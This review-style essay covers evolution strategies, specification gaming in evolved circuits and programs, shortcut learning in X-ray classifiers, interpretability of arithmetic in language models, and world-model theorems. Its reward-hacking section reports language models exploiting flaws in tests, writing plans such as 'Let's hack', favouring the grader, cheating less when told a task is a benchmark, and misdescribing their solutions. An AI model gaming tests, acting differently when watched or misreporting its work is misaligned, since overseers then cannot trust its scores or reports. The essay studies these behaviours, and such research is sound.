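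Selection in these experiments also provides too little information to have supplied the model's knowledge of arithmetic, format and language, though it can adjust how the model uses that knowledge. Choosing 50 networks out of 5,000 provides at most about 400 bits. Evolution strategies (ES) receive more. If each score is a number of correct answers between 0 and 800, then 30 scores per step over 500 steps carry at most about 145,000 bits, or 18 kilobytes. By comparison, the weights of a model with seven billion parameters take up about 14 gigabytes at the usual precision of 16 bits.

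The paradox does not require pretraining. Dailey and colleagues also observed it when ES trained a network with 60,000 weights, starting from random values, to recognise handwritten digits. Recognising digits is far easier than predicting text, so this result gives no reason to think that 30 perturbations per step could train a large language model from random weights.

Sarkar and colleagues trained a small language model from random weights by ES alone. The model predicted text one character at a time and used only integer arithmetic, which suits ES because it needs no derivatives. With 1,048,576 perturbations per step, it reached a loss of 3.40 bits per character. A small network of a different design, trained by backpropagation and plain SGD on the same amount of data per step, reached 3.58. Runs with far fewer perturbations per step did considerably worse, and the largest run used about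 180 times as much processor time as the SGD run. ES can therefore replace gradient descent from the start, at least for a small model, but it took about 35,000 times as many perturbations per step as Qiu and colleagues needed for models that gradient descent had already trained.

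## Case reports: solutions that scored well in unintended ways

All these searches, with or without a gradient, favour whatever improves the score, and sometimes that is a strategy nobody intended. Researchers have described such cases since the 1990s, at first in evolved circuits and programs. Recent cases mostly involve language models that exploit flaws in their tests.

### A circuit that used the physics of its chip

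*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes how artificial evolution produced a circuit that tells a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. The circuit ran on a field-programmable gate array, a chip made of cells that software can rewire. Thompson used 100 cells in one corner of the chip. A string of 1,800 bits determined what each cell computed and which signals it passed to its neighbours. The output was supposed to settle at 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other.

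An engineer would normally use a clock to time the incoming waves, but Thompson did not provide one. Each cell responds within a few billionths of a second, so the cells had to distinguish periods tens of thousands of times longer than their own delays.

The search started from 50 random bit strings. A computer configured the chip with each string, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and measured how far the average output voltage differed between the two tones. The program kept the best string unchanged and bred the other 49 from parents chosen with a preference for high scores, flipping an average of 2.7 bits in each. Thompson's earlier attempts, which had scored only whether the voltage was above or below a threshold, failed. The score based on average voltage rose with slight improvements, unlike the score on a sparse parity task.

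The best circuit in the first generation put out a constant 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best one mostly copied its input to its output. From about generation 4,100, Thompson could see no errors on an oscilloscope.

To find out which cells the circuit needed, Thompson held their outputs at constant values, a few more at a time, and checked whether the circuit still worked. It needed only 32 cells. Some of these had no connected path to the output, yet holding them constant made the circuit worse, in one case severely. Thompson suspected that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling.

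The circuit worked over the 10 °C range the chip was exposed to during evolution, but made errors above or below it. On a different part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, though another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance. It also did worse on a second chip of the same type.

Later tests narrowed down the cause but did not identify it. The circuit appears to be completely inactive during an input pulse, yet within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse's end, its output is correct for a pulse of that length. Neither a simulation nor a copy made from separate components worked. Some physical property of the chip must therefore store the pulse's length.

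That stored length represents the tone in a minimal sense, because it carries information about the tone and the output depends on it. But the circuit did not represent the scoring rule or its reliance on quirks of the silicon, because none of its states carried information about either.

### Evolved programs that passed the wrong test

Thompson wanted an unconventional design and got one that worked, but in other experiments the unintended strategy defeated the purpose. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from the researchers involved.

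In one experiment, simulated animals controlled by small neural networks had to learn which objects were food and which were poison. The researchers randomly changed which objects were which in every generation, so that networks could not inherit the answers. But networks with hardly any connections got high scores while ignoring most of their sensor input. The researchers had always presented food and poison in turn, so a network only had to alternate between eating and not eating. Randomising the order solved the problem.

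GenProg repairs faulty programs by mutating them and counting how many tests each version passes. Researchers gave it a faulty sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. A correct sorting program would have received the same score, so the score alone did not show which strategy the program used.

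Charles Ofria, who studies evolution in self-copying computer programs, wanted to stop his programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant separately and removed any that copied itself faster than its parent. The copying rate eventually rose anyway, because the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received the test's inputs, which were always the same. Lehman and colleagues call this "playing dead", but it required no plan, because the test removed mutants that copied quickly and kept those that happened to halt on its inputs.

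These anecdotes show that such things happen, but not how often. Lehman and colleagues chose theirs from 90 submissions and call the result a "greatest hits" collection. Anecdotes also become simpler when retold. For example, Lehman and colleagues write that Thompson's circuit worked only at the temperature of the laboratory, but Thompson found that it worked across a range of ten degrees.

### A pneumonia detector that recognised hospitals

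Gradient descent also produces unintended strategies, even when the model learns from labelled examples rather than from its own attempts. Researchers call this shortcut learning. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained an image classifier on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In this data, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images.

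The measure of performance was the AUC, the probability that the network gives a random image with pneumonia a higher score than a random image without it. Random guessing gives 0.5. On new images from the two hospitals together, the network reached 0.931, but on the Mount Sinai images alone it reached 0.805, and on the NIH images alone 0.733. On images from a third hospital system, in Indiana, it reached 0.815.

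The combined figure is higher than either separate figure because the hospital is a strong clue to the diagnosis. About 91% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other images came from the NIH. A rule that ranks images only by hospital has an AUC of 0.861. A second network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of the images from these two sources. The metal markers that technicians place beside the patient helped, but most regions of an image were enough by themselves to identify the hospital.

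Zech and colleagues then varied the strength of the clue. They assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the share of those cases from each hospital differed from set to set.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
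| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The Indiana figures are imprecise because that set contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, but the gap is clear in all four unequal sets and almost absent from the equal one. This is much stronger evidence than an anecdote because the researchers controlled the shortcut and could see its effect grow.

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* describes a similar failure, in which models lost half their predictive performance on images from other hospitals. Training on images from a single region did not prevent it.

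The pneumonia network evidently used signs that identified the hospital, but there is no reason to think it represented them as a shortcut. Its training did not distinguish signs of a hospital from signs of disease, since using either lowered the loss.

### How often language models exploit their tests

Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. They usually measure it after training, when the score no longer changes the weights, and treat it as evidence of what training reinforced.

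*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports reward hacking in 0.7% of runs of OpenAI's o3 model on a broad set of software tasks, but in every run of one AI research task. On the research tasks, the model could read the whole scoring program, which may have made exploits easier to find. METR warns that it probably missed some cases, because each of its two detection methods missed exploits that the other found.

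Training also affects how often models take shortcuts. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks with built-in shortcuts and found that the rate of taking them ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, a related model without R1-Zero's heavy reward training, had a rate of 0.6%. Closing the simplest loopholes lowered the rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7%, without reducing success on the tasks.

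Models tend to exploit tasks more often when they can't solve them honestly. Thaman found that some models with exploit rates near zero exploited harder versions of the tasks. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's system card (its published test report) for Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model a rate of 37.5% on coding problems with no honest solution, compared with 45.0% for the older Claude Opus 4.6. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, removed every leaked answer from 20 programming tasks, and nearly all the models still searched for one, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui calls this a "learned shortcut" acquired in training environments where answers did leak, not a sign of intelligence. The searches are consistent with that explanation, but a model that didn't know whether an answer was available might also look for one when it got stuck.

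Telling a model not to cheat has had mixed results. METR ran one research task 20 times with each of several instructions, and Rogero (2026) reproduces the results in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*. The model o3 planned an exploit in 80% of runs with the original instructions, 80% when also asked not to cheat, and 95% when asked to use only methods the designer probably intended. With 20 runs per instruction, the differences could be due to chance. An instruction against hacking had more effect on Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking rate on the impossible problems fell to 20.0%.

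The newest figures vary even more. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports tests by the safety company Gray Swan, which ran each variant of 25 scenarios five times. GPT-6.2 Astra exploited 0.8% of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes another new benchmark, on which Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%.

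Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an exploit. Gray Swan counts a case in which an agent freed up disk space by deleting a file another team was still using, which other researchers might call carelessness. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such tests, therefore treats each rate as specific to its tasks and software. It recommends that reports give the number of runs, the rule for judging an exploit, and whether the model could inspect the scoring.

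Checking every attempt in a sample avoids the bias towards striking cases. *X-Coder* (2026) describes a manual inspection of 700 attempts at competition programming problems by a model trained with rewards. Sixty attempts, or 8.6%, contained an exploit, usually a program with the answers to the sample tests written into it. Fifty-nine of these failed all the hidden tests, and the other also contained a correct general solution, so the exploits contributed almost nothing to the model's score.

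### Whether the model represents the exploit

Thompson had to disable cells in his circuit to learn what it relied on, whereas METR could often read o3's plan in its output. METR also asked o3 whether one of its exploits was what the user intended, and o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its exploits were acceptable. The "no" answers show that o3 could recognise an unwanted plan when asked, but they don't show that it used this knowledge while writing the plan.

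Reasoning that a model writes before it acts is better evidence. Rogero quotes an OpenAI model that, during training, found a way for its program to skip the work without failing the tests, and then wrote "Let's hack." The model's earlier text becomes part of its input, so a written plan can carry information about the flaw in the tests and guide the next step. That is enough for a partial representation of the strategy if the model uses what it writes, which researchers have to test separately.

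Thaman found an explicit rationale in 72% of the exploits and takes this to mean that models often present them as legitimate problem-solving. A model can therefore represent how an exploit works without representing it as a violation.

Researchers can change what a model believes to test whether it uses that information. Rogero describes an experiment of this kind by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI. They trained o3 on statements about what users, developers and the grading program each preferred, then observed what it did when these preferences conflicted. It strongly favoured the grader, and more so at later stages of its reward training. Behaviour that follows what the model was told about the grader is hard to explain as a fixed habit like alternating between food and poison.

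A smaller experiment by peralice resembles Ofria's. On a task with a deliberate loophole, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the first sentence of the prompt identified the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, falling from 57% to 53%. Unlike Ofria's programs, which halted on particular inputs, Fable 5.2 responded to the meaning of a sentence. That sentence may simply have reminded the model to behave well. peralice calls the work very tentative.

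Fable 5.2 misdescribed some of its solutions on the wider benchmark, giving numbers that differed from those in its code. The graders marked these solutions as cheating. peralice, who was checking the results, at first thought the solutions were honest and the graders were wrong.

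## Dissections: the methods trained networks use for arithmetic

Some researchers examine a model's computation directly, because neither a high score nor the model's own explanation reliably shows how it gets its answers. Arithmetic is a good place to start because every sum has one right answer and most people know the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying if necessary, then adding the tens. Researchers can check whether a network uses that method, a table of stored answers or something else.

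### Finding a mechanism and testing it

Anyone who has a network's weights can record all of its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Working out what they mean is harder. One common tool is a probe, a simple formula fitted to predict some quantity, such as the last digit of a sum, from the activations. If a probe works on new examples, the activations carry that information, but the network may not use it. A successful probe therefore meets only half of the definition of a representation.

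To test whether a network uses particular activations to calculate its answer, researchers change them and see whether the answer changes. In ablation, they set some activations to zero or to an average value. In patching, they run the network on two inputs and copy activations from one run into the other. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) describes giving a language model "226 − 68 =" and replacing the activations of one component with those from "21 + 17 =". If the model then becomes less likely to answer 158 and more likely to answer 38, that component matters for the calculation. Researchers call a set of components that together perform most of the calculation a circuit.

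### A network that adds by rotating

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add modulo 113, where numbers start again at 0 after 112, as the hours on a clock start again after 12. The network was a transformer, the design that most language models use. Its single attention layer moved information between positions in the input, and its single layer of 512 neurons processed the information at each position. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

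The network turned out to use trigonometry. It represents each number as an angle and adds two numbers by adding their angles. An ordinary clock shows how this works for 10 + 3 = 1. Each hour is 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle: (0.5, −0.87) for 10 and (0, 1) for 3. Writing A and B for the two angles, the standard formulas give the coordinates of the sum:

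cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

These are the coordinates of 30°, or 1 o'clock. To choose an answer, the network gives every candidate c the score

cos(w(a + b − c))

where a and b are the two numbers and w is the angle per hour. It can compute this score from the coordinates with another formula of the same kind. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns. On the clock, this happens only when a + b − c is zero or a multiple of 12, so the score peaks at the right answer.

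The peak is not very sharp. In the example, 1 scores 1 but 2 scores cos 30°, or 0.87. With 113 numbers on the circle, the right answer's neighbours would score 0.998. The network solves this problem by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order. On a second clock with 150° per hour, 1 and 2 are far apart, and adding the scores from both clocks gives the right answer a clear lead:

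| Candidate answer | Score at 30° per hour | Score at 150° per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 or 12 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 3 or 11 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 or 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 or 9 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 6 or 8 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 7 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The network that Nanda and colleagues examined used five circles, on which consecutive numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 steps apart, respectively. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the numbers just above and below it score about −2.

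Ablation supports this account. Removing any one of the five circles from the network's outputs made the loss much worse, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%, so the remainder was mostly noise. Nanda and colleagues also replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons with formulas from trigonometry, which nobody had given the network. The loss rose by only 3% and the accuracy did not change.

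### From memorising to calculating

The network did not start with this method. Early in training, it got every training example right but did badly on other pairs, which suggests that it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 steps, its accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100%. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) was the first paper to report such late jumps, which are now usually called "grokking".

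In the network Nanda and colleagues studied, the trigonometric method grew steadily before it showed in the results, as the hidden bits did in the parity experiments of Barak and colleagues. Because they knew the final method, Nanda and colleagues could remove the five circles from the network's outputs at each stage of training and measure how much the training loss rose. For the first 1,400 steps, the removal did little harm. Between steps 1,400 and 9,400 it did more and more, although accuracy on new pairs hardly moved. This is evidence against one explanation of grokking, which Nanda and colleagues attribute to Beren Millidge, that SGD wanders at random among weight settings that fit the training data until it reaches one that also works on new data. Random choice of examples cannot explain the change either, because every step used all the training data.

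The jump came only between steps 9,400 and 14,000, when the network lost the memorised answers. The cause seems to be weight decay, a common addition to gradient descent that shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. Memorising and calculating both give a training loss close to zero, but calculating needs smaller weights, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, the networks did not grok. When Nanda and colleagues supplied enough training data, the network improved on new pairs at the same time as on the training examples.

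*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, describes a theory by Varma and colleagues that treats grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a more efficient general one. The theory correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network goes back to memorising when training continues on a much smaller set of examples. The review also cites work in which researchers produced or prevented grokking by changing the size of the starting weights. The long delay before a network generalises therefore depends on the training conditions, and networks can learn general methods without it.

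### Different methods with the same perfect score

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found that some do not add angles. They call adding angles the Clock and the alternative the Pizza. A Pizza network also places the numbers on a circle, but it then takes the midpoint between the two inputs. On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 10 and 3 is (0.25, 0.07). The midpoint of 5 and 8, which also add up to 1, is (−0.68, −0.18). Both lie on the same line through the centre, as does the midpoint of every other pair with that sum. Each answer has its own line, and the area around a line looks like two opposite slices of pizza. The network only has to determine which pair of slices the midpoint is in.

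The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the midpoint can't distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. Pizza networks compensate by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted one such network to a single circle, its accuracy was 32.8%. With three circles it was 91.4%, and the complete network made no errors.

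This weakness also provides a test of which method a network uses, since a Pizza network, unlike a Clock network, should be less confident when its two inputs are further apart on a circle. For the network that Zhong and colleagues examined most closely, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the outputs from a single circle, and the Clock formula for about 75%.

Both methods can reach perfect accuracy, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one a network learns. The network's layout has a large influence. The Clock has to multiply the coordinates of one input by those of the other, which attention layers can do, while the Pizza needs only absolute values, which ordinary neurons can compute. Networks with strong attention therefore tended to learn the Clock, while wider networks or those with weak attention tended to learn the Pizza. Circles are not the most common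 solution. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy arranged the numbers in circles. Others used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

Researchers now dispute whether Clock and Pizza are different algorithms. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, studied whole groups of neurons across hundreds of circuits and concluded that both kinds of network use the same algorithm with equivalent representations. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) identifies the common method as an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets one recover a number from its remainders. For example, 59 is the only number below 60 that leaves remainders 2, 3 and 4 when divided by 3, 4 and 5. On this view, each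 circle narrows down the answer, and together the circles identify it.

Much of the dispute is about the level of description. Rotating and taking midpoints are different operations, and they fail on different inputs when the network has only one circle. But both can still be ways of carrying out the same, more abstract plan, just as two people can both do long division while keeping track of remainders differently.

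### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Ordinary addition does not wrap around, and small networks trained only on it learn other methods. *Understanding Addition In Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023) found that a one-layer transformer handled the digits in parallel, with different procedures for different positions. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) later verified the complete algorithm of such a network, including its rare cases. Nobody has done this for a language model, which learns arithmetic as a small part of learning to predict text.

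*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, answers simple sums without writing any working. Single neurons in such models often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers used the method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, to build a replacement model. It imitates the original's neuron layers using 30 million units, called features, that are easier to interpret. They traced which features affected which others on a given prompt, then tested the resulting diagram by changing activations in the original model.

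For 36 + 59, the diagram has two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer. It includes a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which leads to a feature for a sum near 92. The other path is precise but deals only with the last digits. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 works like an entry in a memorised table, and leads to a feature for sums that end in 5. The only number between 88 and 97 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two paths together give the answer.

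The schoolbook method also uses a memorised table for single digits, but then carries the 1. The diagram has no separate step for carrying, and this sum doesn't need one because the rough estimate is enough to distinguish 95 from 85.

The table entry for 6 and 9 is also useful outside written sums. Lindsey and colleagues searched ordinary documents for places where the feature was active. One was a table of astronomical observations in which a measurement began at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number was likely to be 45. Others were academic citations, which contain no plus sign or request for a sum. For example, the model can work out that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995 by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume.

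When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. The feature therefore represents the last digits in the full sense. The result also counts against the idea that the model has only stored the answers to common sums as text.

The model can also use a sum as an intermediate step. For (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards answering 9. Other features respond to the form of the expression, and the model uses the 9 to reach 27 instead.

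### What the model says about its method

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had got 95 for 36 + 59. It answered that it had added the ones, "carried the 1" and then added the tens. The researchers traced the model's computation in the longer conversation that included this question, and found that the same features contributed to the answer 95. The model's reply correctly explains why the sum is 95, but it does not match the method in the diagram.

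Training does not push a model's explanation of addition to match the method it uses. The model learned to add because doing so improved its predictions of numbers, and it learned to explain addition by predicting explanations that people had written. Two models that both answer 95 and give the schoolbook explanation have the same loss even if they add by different methods, because no term in the loss compares the explanation with the computation. Human raters cannot make that comparison either, since they see the answer and the explanation but not the activations.

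The mismatch is not quite proven, because the diagram is incomplete and could leave out a carrying step. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) raises a related doubt about all the addition circuits found so far. It treats the carry as essential to addition, and suggests that a circuit without one may be incidental to what the model does. It also cites a 2025 experiment by Yan, in which probes found information about carrying in a model's activations, although Yan did not show that the model used it. Carrying is essential to the schoolbook method, but a network can do without an explicit carry if it estimates the size of the sum another way. The swap from 1995 to 1998 also shows that at least the last-digit path affects the answer. The evidence of a mismatch comes from one question about one sum, so it would take more systematic tests to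 find out whether models describe their workings better in other cases.

### A bag of heuristics or an algorithm?

Nikankin and colleagues studied four open models, two from the Llama 3 family plus Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They concluded that the models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers. The bag is a large collection of simple rules that each raise the probability of some answers. One neuron in the smaller Llama model is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when the first number is even, or when the result has a certain remainder when divided by a given number.

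Several rules together can give the answer to 226 − 68, although no single rule does. A rule for results from 150 to 180 would leave 31 whole numbers. A rule for results that end in 8 would narrow these to 158, 168 and 178, and another range rule could exclude the last two. In the Llama model, about 200 neurons in each of the 16 later layers were enough for most of its arithmetic, and 91% of those neurons fitted one of the rule types the researchers had defined.

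Nikankin and colleagues then switched off the neurons one type at a time. On sums to which that type's rule applied, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and it fell less on other sums. The rules also developed gradually. Saved copies of Pythia from training step 23,000 to step 143,000 contained more and more of the final rules. The researchers found no sign that these rules had displaced an earlier method, unlike in grokking, where the network changes method late in training.

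Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B represent a number by its position on a line and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A line combined with a circle makes a helix. The circle that repeats every 10 numbers gives the last digit, the one that repeats every 2 shows whether the number is odd or even, and the line gives the rough size.

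To test this, they replaced GPT-J's activations for one of the numbers with the values that the helix formula predicted, using only nine components. The replacement had 86% as much effect on the right answer's logit as the complete original activations. In their account, attention copies the two helices to the end of the prompt, layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and later layers turn this into an answer. They call this a form of the Clock, but they could not isolate the step that combines the two helices. They also acknowledge that the Clock may be one of several methods the models use together.

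*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, is the most direct test of whether the mechanism is general. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and turns 14 into February. It does this even though it represents the months in a circle and might have moved six places around that circle instead. It uses the same neurons for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums.

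Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* explains the addition as several small problems that the model solves at once. For 6 + 8, the circles of 2, 5 and 10 give remainders of 0, 4 and 4. These remainders fit 4, 14, 24 and so on, and larger circles narrow the choice to 14. Similarly, some parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku compute the last digit of a sum and others its approximate size.

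Feucht and colleagues traced most of the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons there. Setting these to zero cut accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%, while setting all the others in that layer to zero cut it only to 86%. When the researchers copied the relevant activations from the question about August into an unrelated sum, the model tended to answer 14 and never answered with a month. Sometimes it answered 114, probably because the months task never requires a hundreds digit.

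The same technique separated errors in addition from errors in converting the sum to a month. The model often gave the wrong month for questions such as twenty months after October. In 63% of the patching tests with prompts it had answered incorrectly, the activations still produced the correct sum (30 for this question, since October is month 10), so the error came in the conversion.

These findings are hard to explain if the rules are unrelated and tied to prompts in the form "a + b =", because such rules would not be expected to work for months. The findings are easier to reconcile with the measurements of Nikankin and colleagues, since a neuron that is active for even sums looks like a heuristic when studied alone but can also be part of a circle of 2. Feucht and colleagues found that the outputs of neurons with the same period add up to an arrow that points to the right place on the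 circle. The neurons therefore work together more systematically than "bag of heuristics" suggests, but the mechanism is still much less general than the schoolbook algorithm, which works for numbers of any length.

Other work also suggests that the two descriptions can be combined. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) favours heuristics for a different task. It accepts, however, that a model may contain both heuristics and exact computation, and that its tests can't identify a unique algorithm. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that further training of Llama 3.1 8B on the months task sharpened the circles it already had for ordinary numbers. This strengthened parts of the existing adding machinery, even though a circle of 12 would seem to suit months better. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026)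 still describes a unified account of arithmetic in language models as an open problem.

### Missing parts and untested models

Every account of a language model's arithmetic is incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts they tried and chose their published examples from these successes. Even for those examples, they estimate they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Feucht and colleagues did not determine how Llama turns 14 into February. They also had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural size to make the model give a month of their choice, so other parts of the model probably affect the answer too.

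Dissecting a network also takes a few hours of work per circuit, even for prompts of only tens of words, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). The models studied are small or old by current standards. Claude 3.5 Haiku came out in October 2024, and the open models in these experiments mostly have six to eight billion weights. Kantamneni and Tegmark expect that models of other sizes may learn different algorithms.

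The way a model splits numbers into tokens may matter as much as its size. Llama 3.1 8B treats every number up to 999 as a single token, so in the sums researchers gave it, it never received the separate digits that the schoolbook method depends on. Google's Gemma 2 9B receives one digit at a time and must at least combine the digits somehow. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models of this second kind might lead to different conclusions.

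In nearly all these experiments, the model also had to answer immediately, with no written working. Many newer models write out long calculations first. Such a model could write down each carried 1, without any internal circuit that carries it through the whole sum. According to *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, no earlier work had established that such a reasoning model uses a conventional algorithm.

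## When success requires a model of the task, and when it does not

Several theorems address whether a system could succeed at a task without any model of it. They apply to whole classes of systems, regardless of how they were trained, whereas examining the inside of one network cannot show whether another could have succeeded without a model. The theorems rely on strong assumptions, and experiments with trained networks show what can happen when a task does not meet them.

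*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that researchers use the term "world model" for predictive models of dynamics, video generators and learned simulators, among other things. A network might represent the current position in a game without being able to predict where a move would lead. The recent theorems are about prediction, so in them a world model is anything that gives, at least approximately, the probability of each next state after each action.

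### The good regulator theorem

The best-known claim of this kind, and the weakest, comes from Conant and Ashby (1970), *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. They studied regulators such as an airport control tower or the part of a cow's brain that keeps its blood temperature steady. In their setup, the system produces an event, the regulator responds, and the event and response together determine an outcome. A regulator is optimal if the outcome has the lowest possible entropy, a measure of unpredictability that is zero when the outcome is always the same.

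Suppose it is 10 °C outside on half of all days and 20 °C on the others, and a heater can warm a room by 10 degrees. A thermostat that turns the heater on only on cold days keeps the room at 20 °C, so the entropy of the room's temperature is zero. If it left the heater off on one cold day in ten, the room would be at 10 °C on 5% of days, and the entropy would be 0.29 bits.

Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest optimal regulator always responds to the same event in the same way. If a regulator chose at random between responses with different outcomes, it could lower the entropy of the outcomes by choosing the response with the likelier outcome more often. Any randomness left in an optimal regulator therefore doesn't affect the outcome, and removing it leaves a fixed response to each event. Conant and Ashby call this mapping from events to responses a model.

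But a mapping can ignore its input. Suppose the thermostat has another setting that holds the room at 0 °C in any weather. Always using that setting also gives zero entropy, so it counts as optimal, even though the room is freezing and the thermostat's behaviour carries no information about the weather. Conant and Ashby also acknowledge that some equally successful regulators are not models, but call them "unnecessarily complex".

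A discussion of the LessWrong post *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* quotes John Wentworth as saying that the theorem's original paper may have "the most misleading title and summary" he had seen in mathematics. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note that artificial life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model. They prove that an observer can interpret any successful regulator as if it had a model, which does not show that the regulator uses any internal state as one.

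### Agents that can pursue many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) replaces low entropy with success at a wide range of goals. The environment has a finite number of states, and each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability. The agent always sees the exact state, has at least two actions, and can eventually get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between such sequences, and its depth n is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence.

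The agent is a fixed rule that takes a goal and the history so far and gives the next action. For every goal up to depth n, its probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who has this rule can work out each transition probability P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.07 at a depth of 101 and 0.007 at a depth of 10,001. Even an agent that often fails must therefore contain an accurate model if its success rate on long enough sequences exceeds a certain fraction of the best possible rate. The model can still be badly wrong about rare events, because a small absolute error can be many times larger than a small probability.

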